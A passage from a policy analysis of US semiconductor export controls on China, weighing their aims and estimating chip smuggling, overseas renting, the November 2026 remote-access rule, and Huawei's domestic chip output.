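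One aim of the controls is to hold back Chinese chipmaking. Chinese factories cannot buy the best equipment and Chinese firms cannot copy it, so the factories make fewer advanced chips, or worse ones. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022) interprets the first rules as an attempt to "fatally undermine" China's ability to make chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are primarily about AI and that chips are only a means. On that view, a bigger Chinese chip industry matters only if it gives China enough computing power to narrow the gap in AI.

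Restricting chip sales can also undermine restrictions on chipmaking equipment. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and Huawei's suppliers can spend the money on better factories. This was why Khan and Flynn wanted chip sales to China to continue.

**Keeping the world on US hardware.** The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) lists expanding America's "global compute footprint" alongside denying computing power to China. Equipment controls can help with both, because a Chinese chip industry that cannot meet demand at home has little to export. Limits on chip sales help only if foreign buyers accept the conditions rather than look for another supplier.

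The conflict is sharper inside China, because a company that cannot buy American chips cannot stay dependent on them. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), supported keeping advanced chips out of China's military systems but opposed the 2025 restrictions on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. ITIF argued that lost sales would leave American firms with less to spend on research and speed up China's efforts to replace their chips. Even after BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, could not tell whether the objective was to cap China's capability, slow its growth or influence the conditions under which it develops.

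The table gives a test for each aim. Every comparison is with what would have happened without the controls.

| Aim | Success | Leakage | Displacement | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny military uses | China's military and its suppliers have less advanced computing power | They still obtain some restricted chips | They rent chips abroad or use chips below the limit | They have more advanced computing power |
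| Slow frontier AI | Chinese models match a given US model more months after its release | Companies in China train on smuggled chips | Chinese companies train their models in other countries | Chinese models catch up in fewer months |
| Hold back chipmaking | Chinese factories produce fewer advanced chips, measured by their combined TPP | Restricted equipment reaches factories through subsidiaries that BIS has not listed | Factories expand production of older chips | Chinese factories produce more combined TPP |
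| Keep the world on US hardware | US chips supply a larger share of the world's new AI computing power | Chinese chips still win some foreign orders | China gains influence through free AI models instead of chips | US chips supply a smaller share |

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller applied three tests like these. He found that the controls had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese firms out of the market for AI data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

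Each test also needs an end date. Suppose the controls reduce China's output of advanced chips by 50 units a year for five years, then increase it by 40 units a year for the next ten because China has built its own equipment industry. After five years China has made 250 fewer units than it would have without the controls, but after fifteen it has made 150 more. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the controls could be counterproductive if transformative AI is a decade or more away, because China may become self-sufficient first. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years would care much more about the early reduction.

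### Why the counterfactual is hard to estimate

Critics often say that the controls drove China to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says they prompted an "all-out, government-backed effort" at self-sufficiency. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which supports the controls, replies that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its industrial plans in 2015 (FDD 2025). Both could be right, because the controls could have sped up an effort that was already under way. A test for backfire would have to estimate how much of the effort is due to the controls.

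Announcements from China are poor evidence on this point. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. This goal may not be a reaction to the controls, because Khan and Flynn had reported in 2020 that China wanted to move toward chip independence by 2030, and that its share of world chipmaking capacity had already risen from 8% in 2007 to 15%.

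The estimated effect of export controls also depends on which controls the counterfactual leaves out. Miller thinks SMIC would now be second only to Taiwan's TSMC in advanced chips if it had been able to buy EUV machines from 2019. But the Dutch had blocked those sales well before October 2022, so he is judging the whole campaign since 2018. The effect of the 2022 rule alone could be much smaller. The Congo studies had a similar problem, because their results changed depending on whether the analysis started in 2010 or 2014.

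Those studies could compare dozens of territories, but the chip controls have one main target. No combination of other countries' chip industries closely resembles China's, and the nearest candidates, Taiwan and South Korea, may gain business when China loses it. Researchers could compare advanced chips with older ones inside China, but a shift to older chips would distort that comparison, as displacement did in the tin and gold example.

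The rules also changed faster than the industry could respond. BIS revised the 2022 rule after 12 months and again about 14 months later, while a chip factory takes years to build. Companies that expect tighter rules have a reason to buy early. Schneider mentioned a chart in which exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. This could reflect stockpiling, gaps in the rules or growth that would have happened anyway, and the total doesn't show which.

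### Reading a rise in China's share of its own market

Suppose Chinese companies' share of AI chip sales in China rises sharply after the controls. The table shows two hypothetical ways this could happen, in units of computing power sold per year.

| | Without controls | With controls, case A | With controls, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese chips | 200 | 250 | 150 |
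| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 250 |
| Chinese share | 20% | 71% | 60% |

In both cases the Chinese share at least triples, which is a failure for anyone who wants China to keep using American hardware. But total computing power falls by 65% in case A and 75% in case B, as someone trying to slow Chinese AI would want. If the goal is to hold back Chinese chipmaking, the controls backfire in case A, where Chinese companies sell 25% more than they otherwise would, and succeed in case B, where they sell 25% less. The share is almost no guide to military use, since either total could be more than the military needs.

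Even the verdict on chipmaking rests on the assumption that Chinese factories made the Chinese chips. According to Miller, Huawei worked with a shell company that illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC by the end of 2024. Sales figures would count these as Chinese chips, so some of the apparent substitution would be leakage.

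## Watching where restricted chips and rented computing go

Restricted American computing power reaches Chinese companies in two main ways. Smugglers bring some chips into China, which is leakage. Other chips stay in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and Chinese companies use them over a network. This remote access was generally legal until November 2026, so it counts as displacement. Nobody can observe either flow in full, so analysts estimate them from chip designs, court cases, trade statistics, grey-market prices and data-centre construction, all of which can mislead.

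### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia's own response is the easiest to see, because the company publishes what its chips can do. The A800 and H800, its first models for China, exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, below the 2022 limit of 600. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route in October 2023, the licence requirement for a chip like Nvidia's next Chinese model, the H20, began at a TPP of 2,400. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

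TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

This is 1.3% below the limit. By the same measure, an H20 scores only about 15% as high as an H100. But it reads from its memory faster than an H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, therefore urged BIS to extend the controls to chips suited to running models.

BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch counts these roughly 1.5 million chips as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by their 8-bit speed. The unit understates how useful H20s were for running models.

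A chip just below a limit usually shows that the limit affected its design. That doesn't mean the rule failed, because a company training a model on H20s still had far less speed per chip than it would have had with H100s. Sometimes, though, the chip existed before the limit. AMD released the MI325X in 2024, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China. The announcement in the bureau's *News and Updates* names the MI325X, so officials probably chose the limit with that chip in mind.

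### Counting smuggled chips from court cases and sellers

Prosecutions and investigative journalism give the most detailed evidence of smuggling. Epoch counted about 282,000 H100-equivalents in cases alleged in 2024 and 2025, and two cases make up 89% of this total. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that servers worth $510 million arrived there. In the other case, journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

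The number of cases also depends on how hard officials and journalists look. More prosecutions can mean more smuggling or better enforcement, just as a new monitoring project in Congo increased the number of recorded attacks. Cases also take a long time to become public, so they are weak evidence of what is happening now.

To estimate the smuggling that nobody detects, Epoch assumed that authorities and journalists find between 10% and 80% of it, with 25% as the middle value. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The assumption matters a great deal. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be:

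200,000 / 0.8 = 250,000

200,000 / 0.1 = 2,000,000

Epoch's second method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so brokers advertise and journalists can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. As with Russia's shadow fleet, the volume carried is much harder to measure than the number of carriers. Plausible volumes ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

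The table compares Epoch's combined result with the two earlier estimates that it discusses.

| | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is less reassuring than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS model for its count of sellers, so an error in the CNAS estimate would affect all three. If Epoch's middle figure is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If the top of its range is right, they provided more than half.

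According to DigiTimes, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed reports of a black market, saying there was no concrete evidence that anyone was reselling the company's AI chips. His claim is hard to reconcile with the brokers who showed journalists their stock and contracts, but courts have not yet tested most of the large allegations.

### What trade statistics can show

*No Red Flags*, written by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, measured by the electricity they need. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so if all of the chips were B200s, the total would be closer to 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

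SemiAnalysis sells the supply-chain data behind this number, and some of its sources are private, so outsiders can't fully check the number. Its published evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and someone sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore measures servers that pass through other countries, whether legally or not.

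Most types of server are legal to sell to China, and the trade category includes them too. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of these shipments must contain AI chips because their average value is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. An ordinary server might cost $10,000 and one with eight advanced AI chips $450,000. An average of $400,000 would then mean that nearly nine in ten were AI servers:

(400,000 − 10,000) / (450,000 − 10,000) ≈ 89%

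This is good evidence that AI servers are moving through Malaysia and Indonesia. But Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the public statistics "infallible". BIS began allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, and a server full of H200s is also expensive, so you can't tell from a high price whether a server was licensed or smuggled. However, licensed chips have to pass through the United States for testing, so they are a more likely explanation for shipments from there than from Malaysia.

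The trade figures alone don't add up to 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026. At $400,000 per server, with eight chips in each and about 2 kilowatts per chip, that comes to:

11 billion / 400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

220,000 × 2 kilowatts = 0.44 gigawatts

Epoch's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025 would add 0.65 to 0.93 gigawatts, depending on the mix of chip models. Together, the two sources suggest a total of 1.1 to 1.4 gigawatts. That makes SemiAnalysis's claim plausible, although Epoch's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

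Company accounts are much weaker evidence than customs records of where chips go. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72%, but this doesn't show where the chips went.

### Reading grey-market prices

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones because sellers charge for scarcity and risk. Epoch puts typical prices at 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. One seller sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million, while another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a markup of only 28%.

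A rising markup could mean that enforcement is working or that Chinese companies want more chips. The amount smuggled helps to tell these apart.

| Markup | Amount smuggled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Enforcement is stopping more chips |
| Rises | Rises | Demand has grown |
| Falls | Rises | Smuggling has become easier |
| Falls | Falls | Buyers have found an alternative |

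The last row resembles what happened in July 2025, when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to drop because buyers expected to get legal ones. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not tell whether the grey market recovered. Prices are quick to collect but most useful with an estimate of volume, which is the hardest number to get.

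### How renting abroad grew

Until November 2026, US rules mostly restricted where chips could go and which companies could own them, not who could use them over a network. Epoch therefore leaves rented computing out of its smuggling estimates. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes how ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a local company called Aolani. The hardware was worth more than $2.5 billion, compared with the roughly $100 million worth Aolani had previously operated.

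The AI Diffusion Rule's import caps would have limited deals of this size, but BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance BIS issued instead, on preventing diversion and on chips used to train AI models. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) attributes an opening for Chinese companies' overseas units to that decision. BIS moved to close the opening in May 2026 with further guidance on shipments to Chinese firms outside China, but a company can rent chips from a Malaysian owner without having any shipped to it.

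Data-centre construction is a poor measure of this renting. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted in early 2025 that Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. Some of that growth served Chinese customers, but American cloud companies were also building there. Researchers can't identify the customers from floor space or electricity use, so they need lease records or statements from the operators.

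Renting undermined the controls only in part. The chips stayed outside China, where the United States could pressure their owners to cut off access. Chinese developers also kept using American hardware, which served one of the policy's four aims. But for officials trying to slow Chinese AI, a Chinese model trained in Malaysia is as much of a problem as one trained in Beijing.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

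The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that happen with a BIS rule before.

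Under the first part, which covers renting, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of all the chips involved). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same requirement covers Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies.

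Morrison Foerster explain that the rule requires a licence to export or transfer chips for remote access of this kind. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, although some news summaries say it does. The control still applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, and made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

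With a TPP of 15,824 for each H100, the limit on renting works out at:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B and more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They could still train much smaller models or serve many users. The limit therefore fits the rule's aim reasonably well if the chips are all in one place. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia, with a TPP of about 40,000 each, would total about 120 times the limit.

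The rule will probably cause bunching just below its threshold. The newer chips come in racks of 72, and four racks add up to about 11.5 million, so an unusual number of data centres may soon provide Chinese customers with exactly four racks, or with slightly fewer than 758 H100s. To discourage companies from spreading a large order over many sites, BIS counts "linked data centers" as one, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system. Separate sites would be of little use for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to divide up, so most of the bunching is likely to come from data centres used for that.

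Many small customers would rent fewer than 758 chips anyway, so researchers will need to know how large these contracts were before 19 November. They should collect that information now, while operators still have the records and before anyone has a reason to describe old contracts differently.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, are also exempt. BIS considers them less dangerous. But ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, and the same chips can train language models. A sudden rise in the computing that companies declare for recommendations would be another sign of displacement.

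Congress has been considering bills on both problems. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, which matters because Morrison Foerster consider some of the rule's claims about earlier rental deals open to challenge. The House passed it in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation in December. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. That would help detect smuggling but not renting, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is. Any bill that has not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

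### The first effects

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver existing orders. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) adds that one cloud executive had found no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

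The rule does not ban sales to these countries, so the halt looks like over-compliance. If it lasts, a side effect will be that Malaysian companies with no Chinese customers also lose access to chips. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, cites a former Malaysian deputy trade minister who expected demand for AI computing to fall at existing and new data centres across the region. Malaysia was also considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, which could give researchers better records.

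SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nanos and colleagues also report that banks have paused loans for related projects and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The $12.58 billion is a sign of disruption, but it doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, because a delayed contract may go ahead once the provider gets a licence, and a customer who cancels in Malaysia may sign up somewhere else.

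The rule may not have caused all of this. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 7 November, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Banks and suppliers had reasons to avoid Chinese tenants even if BIS had done nothing. A fair estimate of the rule's effect would compare contracts above and below the limit of 12 million, since other pressures should have affected both.

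Chinese customers can now look for computing power in several places. In July 2026 BIS approved licence-free chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies there, although the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. That would displace computing to the place where American officials could most easily monitor it.

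### Which signals would show backfire

Smuggling and renting do not by themselves show that chip controls have backfired. Without controls, Chinese companies could have bought more of the same chips, legally and for less money. Even if 1.6 million chips were smuggled, the controls could still have reduced China's total computing power.

A restriction added to existing ones can backfire more easily, because it may push buyers towards something better than what it took away. The H20 licence requirement is a useful test. Chinese companies had been importing H20s equivalent to about 44,000 H100s a quarter, assuming sales were spread evenly over five quarters. In about three months after April 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips, which Epoch also converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. More than half of these were B200s, which are far more powerful than H20s.

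The evidence suggests substantial leakage but doesn't establish that the restriction backfired. Smuggling appears to have replaced everything the restriction took away, but Epoch's model implies that smugglers were already bringing in about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024. Only the increase caused by the restriction counts against it, and nobody has measured that increase.

The November rule could backfire if chips that Chinese companies used to rent abroad end up in China. The table gives two hypothetical outcomes, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

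| | Without the rule | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Smuggled into China | 300 | 400 | 750 |
| Total | 800 | 500 | 850 |

In outcome A, extra smuggling offsets a quarter of the reduction in renting, and Chinese companies still have much less computing power. In outcome B, they have more than before, so the rule has backfired. Outcome B would require smuggling to more than double, which seems unlikely while suppliers and banks are this nervous. But the chips that data centres are now trying to sell could end up being smuggled. A falling grey-market price in China during a wave of second-hand sales in South-East Asia would be an early warning, especially if the buyers were hard to identify.

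Officials whose main concern is China's military might judge the outcomes differently. They may prefer that Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, where the owner can cut them off, rather than have chips in China, where outsiders can't see who uses them. By that standard, even outcome A might be a backfire, because the number of smuggled chips in China rises from 300,000 to 400,000 and the military needs only a small share of them. These totals exclude chips that China makes itself, such as Huawei's, and a large enough increase in those could make either outcome a backfire.

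## Watching for domestic substitutes, retaliation and lost influence

Smuggling and renting can change within months of a new rule. It takes years to build a domestic chip industry or to lose customers abroad, so officials may not notice either until it is hard to reverse. The closest precedent is the US attempt to control exports of commercial satellites, which critics often say created foreign competitors to US satellite makers.

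### The satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China work out why this rocket and an earlier one had failed, and the US government feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. They stayed there until 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls*.

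In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly had no parts covered by the American rules and so could be launched on Chinese rockets without US permission. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that the American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review gives a fall from 83% to 50%. The levels differ, but both are relative declines of 35% to 40%. In a survey led by the US Air Force, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the trade expert William Reinsch called the market share "permanently lost".

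The American share had started to recover within two years, by 2009. In 2013 it reached 69%, higher than before 1999, while the controls were still in force.

Hoffner doubts that ITAR-free satellites caused much of the earlier fall. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the sale. The first ITAR-free satellite launched in April 2005, too late to explain most of the decline. The dot-com crash had also bankrupted American satellite companies such as Iridium and Globalstar. The most profitable ITAR-free model turned out to contain American parts for which suppliers had neglected to get licences.

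The controls probably still cost American companies sales, especially in China, but nobody has shown how much of the fall they caused. A buyer who wanted to avoid the American rules could have bought an ordinary European satellite, and The Space Review reports that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the rules. The American share in 2013 might have been higher than 69% without the controls.

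Lost sales were a side effect of the satellite controls, which Congress intended to keep technology from China. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes that the controls delayed rivals without stopping them, and that export controls become less effective as a technology spreads. They work best when only a few countries make the product, as with chipmaking equipment.

### China's share of its own market

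The most quoted sign of substitution is Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), gives estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit 7% and Cambricon 5%. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, which implies that it had shipped about 1.2 million then. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from between 300,000 and 400,000, an increase large enough to replace a third to a half of what Nvidia lost.

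The research firm TrendForce expects a bigger shift, with all foreign suppliers together holding only 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). It forecasts a 56% share for Chinese chip suppliers and 23% for chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. Anyone tracking the share should use one firm's figures throughout, because switching from IDC's to TrendForce's would look like a collapse in Nvidia's sales.

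A count of chips is also a poor measure of computing power. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether they included advanced models such as the B200 that exporters cannot legally sell to China. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that Huawei's chips average 0.59 H100-equivalents each, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply.

| If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were all | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | Huawei's H100-equivalents | Huawei's share of the two |
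|---|---|---|---|
| H20s | 100,000 | 340,000 | 77% |
| H200s | 680,000 | 340,000 | 33% |

The same sales figures are therefore compatible with Huawei supplying three times as much computing power as Nvidia or half as much.

The controls did not cause all of the shift in China's AI chip market shares. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) points out that Chinese companies also need their own government's approval to import the Nvidia chips that US rules allow.

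### How much computing power China makes

For anyone trying to slow Chinese AI, total computing power matters more than market share. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, slightly less than 4% of Nvidia's worldwide production of 23 million H100-equivalents.

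This estimate helps test McGuire's December 2025 argument that Huawei could not catch up. McGuire's main scenario had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, and a deliberately aggressive one had it making 800,000. If Epoch is right, the aggressive scenario was the accurate one, and the main scenario underestimated Huawei's production. But even in the aggressive scenario, McGuire expected Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is almost exactly Epoch's figure.

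Nvidia's worldwide production is not the right counterfactual, though, because China would have bought only part of it. China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have received:

0.2 × 23 million = 4.6 million H100-equivalents

They would also have had whatever Huawei made. A generous estimate of what they can actually get in 2026 starts with 1.1 million from all Chinese chipmakers, since Epoch puts Huawei at about 80% of Chinese production. It adds 1.4 million from Nvidia, on the assumption that its sales continue at the same rate and consist entirely of H200s. Finally, it adds 0.7 million smuggled chips, as many in one year as Epoch's central estimate for the whole period up to the end of 2025:

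1.1 + 1.4 + 0.7 = 3.2 million

Chinese companies would have to rent another 1.4 million H100-equivalents abroad to make up the difference. This rough calculation suggests that the controls have so far left China with less computing power, even after substitution and smuggling.

### Memory and factory yields

Some of Huawei's output is only partly Chinese, because AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories are just beginning to make. Epoch divides Huawei's production for 2026 by where the memory comes from.

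| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. These chips look like substitution in the sales figures, but much of that apparent substitution comes from leakage or early buying. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of memory in the last months of 2024, just before the United States restricted it. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. Epoch's estimate of smuggled memory is much weaker because it rests on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

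Processors are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei would need at most 20,000 to make millions of processors. An analyst who watched only SMIC's capacity would therefore greatly overestimate how many finished chips Huawei can assemble.

Factory yields, the share of chips that work, are another slow signal. Chipmakers keep them secret, but the size of a chip gives a clue. One defect can ruin a chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects occur at random and 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the yield for larger chips from the same factory would be:

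665 square millimetres: 0.7^(665/137) ≈ 18%

400 square millimetres: 0.7^(400/137) ≈ 35%

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950 of 2026 also contains two, but each is only about 400 square millimetres. Epoch thinks Huawei accepted smaller processors so that more of them would work, because SMIC was taking over from the more capable Taiwanese factories that had made many of the earlier processors. A return to larger processors would suggest that SMIC's yields had improved, and outsiders could measure the processors by taking a chip apart.

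Huawei's chips remain far behind Nvidia's. At 8-bit precision, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit precision, and Epoch expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

But the gap in total output can narrow even as the gap between individual chips widens. Epoch projects that if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output will rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028. The rise is from 1.4% to 3.2% when output is measured by memory speed.

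### Training, exports and the gap between models

Chinese chips are much more useful for running models than for training the best ones. Training a leading model means coordinating tens of thousands of chips, and Huawei's software for doing so is years behind Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) describes the same division of work across the market.

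Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The controls could eventually weaken that preference. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can fix, making its next chips easier to use. Epoch sees only the beginnings of this cycle so far. A clear sign would be a leading Chinese developer repeatedly training its largest models on Chinese chips when it could have used Nvidia's. A single announcement would be weaker evidence, because Chinese companies have political reasons to say they use domestic chips.

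Huawei's exports are a better test of its chips' quality than its sales in China, since Beijing can't order foreign companies to buy them. In December 2025, McGuire knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. That year the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which had about half as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei would make in China. Announced Huawei deals can also fall through. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, and the government backed away from it a day later.

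Researchers should therefore count the Chinese chips actually running in countries such as Egypt and Malaysia, and find out who paid for them. A few subsidised systems would show that Beijing wants influence. Large orders at full price, while Chinese companies are still short of chips, would be much stronger evidence that the United States is losing customers.

The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to interpret. McGuire reports that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If Chinese companies trained models with *k* times less computing power but were otherwise equally good at it, they would be behind by:

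delay in months = 12 × ln *k* / ln 4.2

The delay would be 13 months with a fifth as much computing power and 27 months with a twenty-fifth, which is roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. The best Chinese models are usually only some months behind, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference, for instance by training on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, getting more out of each chip, or learning from American models and published research.

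The gap could therefore narrow even if the chip controls were working as intended. A narrower gap would not prove that the controls had backfired either, since Chinese companies might have caught up faster with more chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. To learn anything about the controls from the gap, researchers need to record which chips each Chinese developer used, in which country it used them, and how its model scored.

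### What economists have measured

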